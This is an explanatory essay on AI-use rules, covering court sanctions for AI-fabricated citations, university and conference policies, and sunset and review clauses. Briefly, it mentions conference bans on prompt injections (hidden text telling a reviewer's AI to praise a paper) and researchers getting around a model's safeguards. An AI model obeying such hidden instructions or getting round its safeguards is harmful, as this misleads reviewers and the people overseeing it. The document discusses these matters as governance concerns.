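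The opinion mostly restates old duties. According to the summary in *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), by the legal technology company Vaquill, the duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does. The duty of candor requires them to review AI output carefully to avoid making false statements to a court. Senior lawyers must set policies and supervise. The opinion is more specific about confidentiality. Lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. That advice depends on how a product handles data, so it may need revising sooner than the duty of confidentiality itself.

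The duty of candor has had by far the most public test. AI systems sometimes make things up, and lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case, two New York lawyers cited fake opinions from ChatGPT and stood by them when challenged. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules. Rule 11 doesn't mention AI, but it applied because a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments.

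Vaquill lists 19 American matters in which courts penalized lawyers over fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Five of them show how many older powers the courts could use:

| Case | What the lawyers filed | Basis for the penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Fake opinions from ChatGPT | Rule 11 or the court's inherent authority | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 | 15 nonexistent cases and invented quotations | Rule 11 | $110,204, mostly the other side's legal fees |
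| *In re Nwaubani*, March 2026 | Three nonexistent cases | A general rule of professional conduct | Public admonishment |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, March 2026 | More than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact | An appellate rule and inherent authority | $15,000 per lawyer, plus fees and costs |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Several nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations | An appellate rule | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

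In *Nwaubani*, the lawyer denied using AI, and the court did not decide whether that was true. It held that citing nonexistent cases broke the rule regardless of how the citations were produced. Enforcing a rule against unverified AI text would have required proof that the text came from AI.

The old duties also applied to new kinds of errors. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with a research tool built for lawyers. Every case cited was real, but three quotations were invented and the lawyer had misstated what two of the cases decided. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal. A 2023 rule about "fake cases from chatbots" would have covered neither the tool nor the errors.

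### Whether the old duties deterred anyone

A rule can last without working. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from many countries in which a judge found or implied that someone relied on invented material. By Vaquill's count, American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 10. The 2026 total will probably be more than double the 2025 total.

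The worldwide count was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It reached 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, or about 5.3 additions a day in the first period and 5.0 in the second. The problem has grown a lot since 2024, but the database grew at a steady pace for most of 2026. If lawyers' use of AI kept increasing over those months, the steady pace might mean that they were also checking more carefully, but it might equally mean that judges and the database couldn't keep up.

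These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. About 59% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who have to follow court rules but not the legal profession's code of conduct. The rise in cases is therefore weak evidence about what lawyers' duties achieve.

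In July 2025 an Alabama federal court said that reprimands and modest fines had not deterred lawyers enough, and the court in *Whiting* wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate." A court in Colorado fined a lawyer for MyPillow's chief executive, Mike Lindell, in July 2025 for a filing with nearly 30 defective citations. Ten months later it fined the same lawyer for another bad citation, and the judge doubted that the second mistake was only human error.

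More detailed rules would not obviously have prevented these cases. Kaplow's argument for detail is that it helps people find out what the law requires, but every lawyer already knows that a cited case has to exist. The lawyers in these cases failed to check, or trusted a colleague or a chatbot to have checked. A new rule would help only if it made more lawyers read the cases they cite.

### Courts that wrote rules about AI

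Many judges have tried AI-specific rules. The Middle District of Florida's *In re: Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires everyone who files a document with one federal judge in Jacksonville to certify either that they used no generative AI or that a person checked whatever it drafted. The Western District of North Carolina went further and told lawyers to certify that they had not used AI to prepare a brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

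The Northern District of Ohio's *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* shows how product names can undermine a detailed rule. The judge banned the use of AI in preparing any filing but exempted information from legal search engines "such as Westlaw or LexisNexis" and internet search engines "such as Google or Bing." A lawyer who copies the AI-written summary from the top of a Google search has arguably both broken the ban and stayed within the exemption. Exempting legal products isn't safe either, since UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Newer versions may well do better, but *Farris* shows that the problem persisted.

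The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule in 2023. More than a dozen lawyers objected that it was unnecessary or ambiguous, or would discourage good uses of AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). The judges dropped the proposal. The court's *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminds lawyers that they already have to check their filings and that "I used AI" will not be an excuse. In February 2026 the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and repeated that its existing rules were sufficient (Fifth Circuit, 2026). But the judges wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better," as Legal Newsline reported.

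Other judges have reached similar conclusions. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew an AI order after almost a year because it was slightly burdensome and no longer necessary, according to Law360. Another order, the Northern District of Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mostly tells people who use AI to obey the existing rules.

Courts with AI-specific rules have kept seeing fake citations too. The Eastern District of Texas has a local rule that requires lawyers to verify AI content, yet one of its courts later added a disclosure requirement. The Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order on Disclosure and Certification Requirements* explains that more and more filings relied on AI, which often produces fake authorities. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. A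 fair comparison would need the share of filings with invented citations in courts with and without AI orders, but the database counts only the cases that judges caught.

Florida found a useful middle course between principles and detailed rules. Several of its local courts had their own AI disclosure and certification requirements, so a lawyer's duties varied by courthouse. On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) replaced these requirements with one statewide rule. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited," and courts can punish a false representation. According to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations with New Rule* (2026), the requirement also covers people without a lawyer. Four days after the court issued the rule, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) rescinded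 that circuit's AI order.

The judges made this change because of AI, but the new duty applies to every citation, whatever tool produced it, so better models will not make this detailed rule obsolete. Its narrowness is a weakness, because a lawyer could cite a real case accurately but misdescribe what it decided, as in *Farris*, arguably without breaking the new sentence. The older general duties still cover that, which is a good reason to keep the principle when adding detailed rules.

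### Britain's principles for regulators

The British government has tried principles on a much larger scale. Its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The government chose not to create an AI regulator or put the principles into law. In 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for applying the principles.

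At the end of 2025, the principles still had no statutory force. The government elected in 2024 had promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill. Regulators could act on AI only through the powers they already had, such as those over personal data or medical devices.

This resembles the lawyers' position in that both rely on older binding duties. But judges can apply a lawyer's duties to a particular brief. A principle such as fairness gives much less protection where no regulator clearly has the power or the staff to investigate. For instance, a company that screens job applicants may be subject to both data protection law and equality law, which different bodies enforce, and a rejected applicant may not know which body to approach. The framework has needed little amendment, partly because it doesn't commit the government to much.

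### Nine rules at American universities

American universities combine general and detailed rules, though usually not by design. Mehreen and colleagues analyzed 694 documents from 101 highly ranked universities and found nine recurring rules. They then interviewed 20 students and 20 instructors, each of whom chose three or four of the rules to discuss.

| Rule | Universities | What people described in interviews |
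|---|---|---|
| Check with your instructor before using AI | 101 | More work for instructors, and students afraid to ask |
| You are accountable for errors and bias in AI output | 98 | Students accepted this, and several checked the output |
| Disclose AI use | 96 | Easy to do, but often too vague to be informative |
| Submit only your own work | 93 | Unclear how much help is allowed |
| Never share confidential information with AI | 92 | Little comment |
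| Do not generate content with AI | 91 | Hard to enforce, and some students ignored it |
| Use AI only for specified purposes | 91 | The right purposes depend on what the course teaches |
| Unacceptable use brings penalties | 87 | Fear of unfair treatment |
| Passing off AI content as your own is dishonest | 77 | Some students hid their use |

AI agents collected the documents and labeled the passages. A researcher checked 342 of the labels and confirmed 331. Nobody tested how many relevant passages the agents missed, so the counts could be somewhat low.

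The researchers argue that a rule's wording affects whether students are open about using AI. Discussing the rule on passing off AI content, one student said, "I pretend not to use it." Another expected instructors to grade more critically if students disclosed using AI. By contrast, a student whose instructor encouraged AI and asked only for proper citations described crediting it as routine. Students also readily accepted responsibility for errors. One explained, "you're the one submitting it at the end of the day."

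This is suggestive, but wording is only part of the difference. A rule against passing off AI text and a rule about responsibility for errors impose different duties, and instructors who write friendly sentences about AI are probably friendlier in general. The interviews can't separate these effects. To test wording, a university could give similar classes the same duty and penalty in two versions, such as "Failure to disclose AI use is misconduct" and "Add a note on how you used AI so that your instructor can follow your work," and compare how many students disclose.

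Even if the friendlier version works better, a university can't drop penalties from its rules altogether. It can keep them in the misconduct policy, where a panel needs them, and use the assignment sheet to explain what students should do. Students should still be able to find out the penalty before they take the risk.

### Who pays when the center delegates

All 101 universities had at least one document that deferred to instructors or required their approval. This lets the people who know the course decide. One instructor in a reading and writing course would not allow AI summaries of the assigned texts because students had to learn to summarize them. Another thought that a total ban suited some courses, but that courses that prepare students for jobs should teach them to use AI well.

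Delegation also shifts some of the work Kaplow describes from the committee to instructors. If a university spends 60 hours adopting a principle and then asks 1,000 instructors to spend two hours each turning it into a course policy, the total is 2,060 hours. Most of those hours won't appear in the committee's records, and many instructors will have solved the same problem separately.

Approving individual requests takes even more time. One instructor told Mehreen and colleagues that the approval rule was reasonable in principle but impractical with 200 students. If each student asks about three assignments and each answer takes two minutes, the instructor spends 20 hours on email. Strict rules also take time to enforce. Another instructor had seen colleagues with total bans spend much of their time looking for AI use, meeting students and reporting cases.

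Asking can seem risky to students too. One student decided not to ask, partly to avoid learning that AI was forbidden while everyone else was using it. The rule relies on unsure students to ask, but those who expect to hear "no" have a good reason to stay quiet. Posting the answer removes that problem because students can read it without identifying themselves.

A menu of ready-made course policies like MIT's, with a default for instructors who pick none, avoids much of this burden. The committee does most of the work once, and an instructor with an unusual course can still write a different rule.

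### A department that listed the tools

Some departments have chosen detailed rules. News For Wombats' *Our AI policy* (2026) reproduces a policy on theses and dissertations that the philosopher P.D. Magnus drafted over the summer of 2026. The department approved it on the understanding that they would revisit it the following year.

Students may not have AI write any part of a thesis, make its figures, build or format its bibliography, or edit whole passages freely. They may use tools that suggest changes to a sentence or less, if they can accept or reject each change. The policy names Grammarly and the grammar checkers in Microsoft Word and Google Docs as examples, but excludes the fully generative features of those programs. It also allows reference managers such as Zotero. Students must declare any permitted AI use in a section or footnote.

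A rule this specific gives students more certainty than "submit your own work." A student who sees a suggested comma with buttons to accept or reject it knows at once that the tool is allowed. Students don't have to ask a supervisor, and supervisors are less likely to give different answers. A student accused of misconduct can also point to the exact line that permitted the edit. This matters a great deal for a thesis, which may have taken years.

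New products could unsettle some of the lines more easily than others:

| Line in the policy | Possible new product | Effect on the line |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write any part of the thesis | An assistant built into a browser or operating system | None, because the ban applies wherever the AI runs |
| Grammarly and the checkers in Word and Google Docs are acceptable examples | A checker that rewrites whole paragraphs by default | The example misleads students, but the accept-or-reject test still gives an answer |
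| Tools may suggest changes to a sentence or less | A tool that suggests a better version of every sentence in a chapter | A student could accept 500 changes, obey the rule and keep few of their own words |
| Reference managers are allowed because they follow programmed rules | A reference manager that fills in missing details with a language model | The name and the reason now point in opposite directions |
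| AI may not format a list of sources | A model that formats citations without mistakes | The ban is still clear, but harder to justify |
| AI brainstorming is "not explicitly prohibited" | An agent that reads the literature and devises the whole argument | The policy allows much more than the department probably had in mind |

The product names are the smallest of these problems, because they only illustrate a test and the department can change them in a minute. The one-sentence limit is a more serious problem. It is meant to limit how much of the writing isn't the student's, and it no longer does that once a tool can improve every sentence separately.

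Brainstorming is the least detailed part of the policy because members of the department disagreed about it. Committee members can agree on "honest work" while meaning different things by it, but writing a detailed list exposes their disagreements. The 240 hours of drafting in the earlier example could easily understate how much harder this makes detailed rules to write.

The department could fix the two weakest lines by putting a principle above the list: "The argument and the wording of a thesis must be substantially the student's own." A student who had an agent devise the argument or accepted 500 rewritten sentences could then no longer claim that the policy didn't cover it. The department would also have to promise that ordinary grammar corrections never count against a student under this principle, to keep the certainty that makes the list useful.

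## Setting expiry dates and reviews

The philosophy department that listed permitted tools agreed to revisit its policy the following year, but the policy stays in force if everyone forgets. A drafter can choose a different outcome by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts.

| | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunset clause** | "This list of tools ends on July 31 unless the faculty renews it." | The list ends. |
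| **Review clause** | "The provost must review this list by July 31." | The list stays in force. |
| **Review trigger** (an event, other than a date, that obliges an institution to reopen a rule) | "The provost must reopen this list within 30 days if a supplier changes how it handles student data." | The list stays in force, and people may not know that anything has happened. |

From 1264 to 1827, the University of Oxford required everyone taking a Master of Arts degree to swear never to be reconciled with a man called Henry Symeonis. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains that Symeonis had murdered a student and the king had pardoned him. By 1608 the reason for the oath had been forgotten, and an antiquary guessed it wrongly. The university still refused to drop the oath in 1651. A sunset clause would have required the university to find a reason to keep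 it.

The effect of letting a rule lapse depends on the rules around it. Curtin University's guidance forbids students to use AI without written permission, so if a list of permitted tools lapsed there, students would lose those tools. At a university that normally allows AI, students could use a banned tool once the ban lapsed. If the housing office's clause lapsed, an AI agent could again refuse people homes without any official reading the letters. Rules that protect people should usually have a review clause instead of an expiry date.

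### The case for temporary rules

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in its default, which is that it ends unless the legislature renews it, rather than continuing until the legislature repeals it. Passing a renewal or a repeal takes so much work that the default often decides the outcome. American lawmakers have used end dates since colonial times, and the US Constitution allows Congress to fund an army for only two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would make Congress regularly reconsider whether to keep an army.

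Gersen's best argument for expiry dates is that lawmakers usually know more when they renew a law than when they first pass it, so they have a better chance of getting it right. An expiry date also gives an overreaction time to fade before the law comes up for renewal. People tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and politicians often have to respond. A university that banned chatbots in a panic in early 2023 would have done less harm if the ban had ended that summer.

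The same reasoning implies that some rules shouldn't expire. If a rule was probably right when it was adopted, having to renew it wastes time and gives its opponents an easy chance to end it. A university gains nothing, for example, by voting every year on whether to require that cited sources exist.

Temporary rules don't necessarily take more work than permanent ones. An institution has to pass a temporary rule again to keep it, but opponents of a three-year rule have little reason to fight it in the second year when they can wait for it to expire. Gersen notes that a distant end date mostly removes this advantage, because people treat a ten-year rule as permanent until the end approaches.

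Legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás has studied sunset clauses alongside experimental legislation, in which lawmakers try a rule for a fixed period to see how it works. One form is the regulatory sandbox, which *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes as a temporary regime that waives or changes requirements for a limited number of businesses. An experiment takes more planning than a sunset clause because someone has to decide beforehand what to measure. For example, a university could allow AI outlines in half the sections of a large course for one term, then compare how well students in each group explain their essays. If it only set an end date for the rule, it might learn little beyond what people complained about.

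In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) is much more skeptical, arguing that sunset provisions lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. Part of the argument concerns how Congress estimates the cost of its bills, a process with no close equivalent in a faculty senate. But Kysar also doubts that end dates tend to give lawmakers better information, and that doubt applies to any committee that renews a rule without gathering new facts.

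### What sunset reviews did in American states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. These laws mostly put end dates on agencies, especially the small boards that license professions. They are a rough guide for rules on AI use, but they have a much longer record than those rules do.

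*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) is the earliest large count. It was produced for Common Cause, a group that had campaigned for these laws. The 35 states surveyed had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies. They ended almost one in five, changed one in three, and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. Some of the agencies they ended were already inactive. Mississippi scheduled 16 for review in 1980 and found that only one was functioning.

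Terminations were probably rarer later. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014, of which 104 (21%) ended a board or law. Ohio accounted for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The other ten states ended 25 of the 231 they reviewed, or about 11%. Alaska reviewed 17 and ended none.

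If so few reviews end anything, their value depends mostly on what they change. Texas has one of the most thorough processes. Each agency evaluates itself, the staff of a sunset commission analyze it separately, the commission holds hearings, and the legislature votes. In the 2024–25 cycle, the commission reviewed 13 bodies, and the legislature enacted three quarters of the funding and statutory changes it proposed, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center. Reviews can also help before they start. A third of the states told Common Cause that agencies had fixed problems beforehand.

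In the Common Cause survey, reviews took a median of 500 staff hours and cost an average of nearly $12,000, unadjusted for inflation. Half the states complained that reviews took too long. Tennessee dealt with this by spending 6,000 hours reviewing its department of mental health and fewer than 50 reviewing four agricultural boards combined. A university could similarly spend an afternoon reviewing its honesty rule and most of a month reviewing its rules for AI agents.

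It is unclear whether sunset laws saved states money overall. The Knee Regulatory Research Center reports that Texas saved $17 for every dollar it spent on reviews, but such figures depend on guesses about what the state would otherwise have spent. A dissertation that Baugus and Bose cite found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) estimates that sunset provisions raised a state's output per person by $14,000, or 59.8%. That is very hard to believe, because sunset reviews mostly cover licensing boards. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which lobbies for changes in state policy. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* has more plausible practical advice. It warns that end dates become "symbolic deadlines" unless the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active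 choice.

### Dates in three AI rules

Utah set one of the first state AI laws to expire after a year. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and, among other things, required people in licensed professions, such as nurses and accountants, to disclose when clients were dealing with generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to July 1, 2027, and a companion bill revised the disclosure duties and protected certain disclosures from penalties. Legislators changed the law as well as renewing it, though they might have changed it without a deadline.

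As of December 2026, the act is in force, but it will lapse in July 2027 unless legislators extend it in that year's session. The *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) rewrote much of the act but left its end date unchanged. According to a legislative staff paper, provisions whose end dates are listed in one chapter of Utah law go to a committee for a sunset review. The AI act's end date is in a different chapter, so the act apparently has no guaranteed review before it expires.

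The act also has a sandbox, which lets a company get a temporary agreement that relaxes particular rules while it tries out an AI product. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the 2026 amendments raised the number of possible extensions from one to two, for a maximum of three years. The company has to request an extension at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the state has to answer before it expires. This is a good design because the exemption ends by default, but the company knows in advance whether it will continue.

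Charles Darwin University in Australia gave its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) a review date but no expiry date. The policy took effect on February 18, 2026, and its review starts exactly a year later. If the review takes seven months, as MIT's report did, the policy will be 19 months old before anyone can replace it. At Brown's pace of 16 months, it would be 28 months old. A review clause should set a deadline for finishing the review and require the university to publish the result even if nothing changes.

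The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess each year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on the whole act. If a report is late, the rules stay in force. The Commission's power to amend the high-risk list and the compute threshold lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, so it works much like a permanent power.

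Review dates also don't control when rules change. The EU postponed the act's high-risk rules years before the first full report was due.

### Conferences that write new rules every year

Research conferences get something close to a sunset clause for free. Each edition needs new instructions for authors and reviewers, so somebody has to decide every year what to say about AI. These are the main rules from three large machine-learning conferences, where "LLM" means a large language model, the kind behind chatbots:

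| Edition | Main rules on AI use |
|---|---|
| **ICML 2023** | Authors may not include text written by an LLM, except as part of an experiment. |
| **ICML 2026** | Reviewers follow one of two policies: no LLMs, or limited help with understanding papers and polishing reviews. |
| **ICLR 2023** | Papers were due two months before ChatGPT came out. |
| **ICLR 2026** | Authors and reviewers must disclose any LLM use and are responsible for the results. |
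| **ICLR 2027** | Authors must include a statement on AI use, and there are limits on how many papers each may submit. |
| **NeurIPS 2023** | Authors may use any tool, but must describe it if it matters to their method. |
| **NeurIPS 2025** | Much the same for authors. Reviewers may not share submissions with any LLM. |
| **NeurIPS 2026** | The rules for authors now mention agents. Reviewers may not share submissions with "unsanctioned" LLMs. |

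The rules for authors at NeurIPS have hardly changed, because they mostly impose a general duty to take responsibility for the paper. The rules for reviewers have changed more. In 2025 NeurIPS forbade reviewers to show a submission to any LLM, but the wording of the NeurIPS handbook (2026) would allow the organizers to approve some. The new handbook also bans prompt injections, such as invisible text instructing a reviewer's AI to praise the paper.

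In its 2026 policy, ICLR had already treated hidden prompts as attempted collusion under its standing Code of Ethics. It also based its two main AI rules on that code. The organizers could therefore keep the principles unchanged and spend their time on the examples, which are the part that goes out of date.

ICML surveyed its community twice in November 2025 and found a wide range of views on AI in reviewing, so it ran two policies at once. Authors could ban LLMs from the review of their paper, but only if they were willing to review under the same ban. The organizers also reserved the right to assign some reviewers to a policy at random, compare the results and use them to write later policies. This closely resembles the experimental legislation Ranchordás describes. NeurIPS ran its own experiment on reviewers' use of LLMs in 2026.

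After several rounds of rewriting, the organizers had learned that their community disagreed and that they needed data to settle some of the disagreement. That is useful, but it doesn't prove that each year's rules were better than the last. Organizers may also end up copying old rules when they do an annual rewrite. For example, the 2025 and 2026 NeurIPS rules warn in nearly the same words that AI may produce "hallucinations when generating plots". The warning may well still be true, but organizers can repeat it without testing it.

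Universities can't copy the conferences exactly. A paper usually falls under the rules of one edition of a conference, while a student may spend four years under the same university's rules. The conferences also have a firm deadline for setting their rules, because authors need instructions before they submit.

### How long the interval should be

The best interval depends on how much a review costs and how quickly the rule gets worse. Suppose a review costs C hours and resets the rule to a state in which it causes no disputes. Each month after that, the time people spend on disputes rises by h hours a month. If the institution reviews the rule every T months, the average monthly cost is:

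**C/T + hT/2**

Here C/T is the cost of the review spread over the interval, and hT/2 is the average monthly cost of disputes. A longer interval lowers the cost of reviews but raises the cost of disputes. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

**T = √(2C/h)**

If a review takes 200 hours and the monthly time spent on disputes grows by 4 hours each month between reviews, a review every 10 months keeps the total time lowest. Reviews and disputes then take an average of 20 hours a month each.

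| | C | h | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 4 | 10 months |
| Rule gets worse four times as fast | 200 | 16 | 5 months |
| Rule gets worse a quarter as fast | 200 | 1 | 20 months |
| Review costs four times as much | 800 | 4 | 20 months |

The review interval shrinks with the square root of the rate at which the rule gets worse, so it halves only when the rule gets worse four times as fast. A committee that hears AI progress has doubled in speed should shorten a 10-month interval to about 7 months, and only if disputes have doubled too.

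A small error in the review interval makes little difference. In the original example, reviewing every 12 months instead of 10 raises the average burden from 40 hours a month to 40.7, so a university may as well follow the academic year. Reviewing every three years would raise it to about 78.

The formula is misleading if C includes only the committee's time. Suppose 2,000 instructors also each spend half an hour reading and applying every revision. That adds 1,000 hours, so C is 1,200 and the best interval is over two years. That time is a good reason to review a rule often but change it only when the improvement is worth everyone's time.

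Disputes are also an incomplete measure of harm. A student who gives up useful software because the rule is unclear never appears in the records, and neither does an official who pastes confidential files into a chatbot without getting caught. A new rule has no history of disputes, so its first interval will be a guess. The university could start with a year, record the hours, and calculate h.

Finally, the formula assumes that a rule gets worse steadily, when it may work well for nine months and fail in a week.

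### Events that should reopen a rule

Review triggers are for sudden failures. A trigger such as "when AI advances significantly" is nearly useless, since one person could argue that this happens every month and another that it hasn't happened yet. It is better to name something a particular person will notice:

- The contracts office learns that a supplier will start training its models on what staff type.
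- Three appeals in one term turn on the meaning of the same sentence.
- A tool that students can get for free passes the take-home exam in the department's yearly test.

Each of these relates to an assumption behind a rule. The trigger should also specify who must act and how soon. Otherwise, the contracts office may send an email that nobody answers.

Adding a trigger for everything would make the committee reopen rules too often. If a rule has five unrelated triggers, and each has a one-in-five chance of going off in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The committee would reopen the rule in about two years out of three and spend 200 hours on it each time. One way to limit this is for the committee to reopen only the line the trigger affects.

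A trigger can also fail without anyone noticing. If the department stops running its yearly test, the exam rule will look fine indefinitely. Any rule with a trigger should therefore also have a review date.

### What can go wrong with an expiry date

Renewal can become routine. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and Gersen mentions "temporary" laws for the Japanese textile industry that lasted 20 years through extensions. An institution can make this less likely by requiring new evidence for each renewal, such as another run of the case test, and by assigning the review to someone who didn't write the rule. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, similarly proposes that inspectors general check whether the predicted costs and benefits of American regulations appeared. Renewing a rule unchanged is fine if someone has checked that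 it still works.

A rule can also lapse by accident, leaving a gap. Utah's extension bill would ordinarily have taken effect on May 7, 2025, six days after the AI act was due to end. To avoid this, the bill provided that it would take effect when the governor signed it if two-thirds of each house had approved it. The simplest protection is to start early, and states in the Common Cause survey began planning their reviews 18 months ahead on average. Colorado also gives an agency a year to wind up after its end date.

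The rule should also specify what happens to unfinished cases. America's first bankruptcy law, passed in 1800 to last about five years, provided that its expiry would not interrupt proceedings already under way. A university needs a similar clause so that a student who broke a rule in June can still be disciplined after it expires in July.

An end date gives leverage to people who want no rule at all, because they can delay renewal instead of winning a majority for repeal. The American ban on certain assault weapons expired this way in 2004, despite proposals to make it permanent. A 2025 executive order that Jones Day describes would put end dates on many existing federal regulations and allow extensions of up to five years at a time after public comment. Under such a system, an official who dislikes a regulation can let it expire by doing nothing. Organized groups also have an advantage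 in reviews. A third of the states told Common Cause that they heard only from the licensed professionals whose boards were under review.

An expiry date gives leverage to whoever can block a renewal, but a permanent rule also gives leverage to whoever can block a repeal. Elbridge Gerry made this point about permanent rules in the first Congress, when he argued for an end date on a tax law. A drafter can reduce both problems with a fallback that neither side much likes. For example, a rule could say: "This list of permitted tools ends on July 31. If the committee has not replaced it, it continues until December 31, after which students need their instructor's permission for any tool on it." Supporters of the list would then have a reason to finish on time, and opponents who blocked a replacement would get only a stricter default, not the end of all rules on AI. The rule should allow only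 one extension.

Expiry dates can also make it harder for people to plan. A doctoral student who designs a project around an AI tool could lose permission to use it halfway through. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordas, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be needed for laws to keep up with society, and that keeping up makes them more certain in the long run. This is a fair defense of sunset clauses in general, but it does little to help the student. A university can make planning easier by having its rules expire between terms, announcing replacements a few months ahead, and judging work by the rules in force when the student did it. For a thesis, it could let the student keep an approved use until graduation, unless the tool has become unsafe for confidential data.

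## Revising the rule in time

An expiry date or a review trigger can reopen a rule, but somebody still has to change it and tell people. The table divides this work into six steps. It uses invented times for a hypothetical university where students have begun to let a cheap AI agent take their weekly quizzes.

| Step | Ordinary time | Shortened time | What the shortcut costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the change | 3 months | 1 week | Part of somebody's working week |
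| Deciding whether it matters | 1 month | 1 week | More mistakes, because fewer people look |
| Drafting | 3 months | 1 week | The chance to fix other weak lines in the rule |
| Consulting | 4 months | 3 weeks | Objections from people nobody asked |
| Approving | 2 months | 1 day | A vote by an academic or elected body |
| Telling people | 1 month | 2 weeks | Very little |

The shortcuts cut the total from 14 months to about eight weeks. About six of the months saved come from noticing, drafting and telling people faster, so the university could save that time without changing its consultation or its vote.

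### Noticing a change

A committee that meets once a term can easily miss a change for months. McIntosh describes three "clocks" in *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*. AI developers work in weeks, institutions work in committee, semester and procurement cycles, and teachers and professional staff decide daily whether and how to use the latest tool. McIntosh doesn't think anyone can synchronize them. Rushing a committee removes the deliberation that makes its decisions legitimate, and stopping people from experimenting hides what they actually do.

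McIntosh proposes keeping the committee's pace the same but giving it better information. The university would name a person or small team to follow AI developments and find out how staff are using the tools. The committee would decide in advance what they must report. It would have to consider the reports but wouldn't have to follow their advice. Universities often treat legal advice this way, sending a proposal back if the lawyers haven't seen it. The same person or team would also explain the committee's decisions to staff.

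This proposal requires few resources and seems sensible, but nobody has tested it. McIntosh, who works for RMIT University Vietnam and holds a Google fellowship, gives one example. An RMIT deputy vice-chancellor presented the university's AI strategy to a staff network of more than 900 people and took their questions. The example covers only the part of the proposal that involves a leader listening to staff.

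The committee could also easily satisfy a duty to consider a report by just noting it. It could instead be required to record, for each item, whether the rule still works, the guidance needs changing, or the rule itself needs changing. Whoever writes the reports also decides what the committee hears about, and an enthusiast may report new abilities more readily than new problems. Having several people report would help. Imperial College has appointed "AI futurists" in each faculty, according to Curnock Cook and Brennan's *From AI prohibition to integration*. The futurists' main purpose is to encourage innovation, but people in such posts could also report problems in their own subjects.

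### When an approved tool disappears

McIntosh's example of a sudden change is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was released on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

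A US official confirmed the order to Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried as *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions. Fable 5 came back on July 1 after 19 days offline.

A rule that named Fable 5 as the only approved tool would have left staff without an approved tool that evening, although Anthropic's other models still worked. A rule that approved "Claude" in general would have remained usable after the withdrawal, but might have needed review when Fable was released. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable, which it called a policy change. A university that had approved Claude on the understanding that Anthropic kept less data would have needed to check whether its approval still held.

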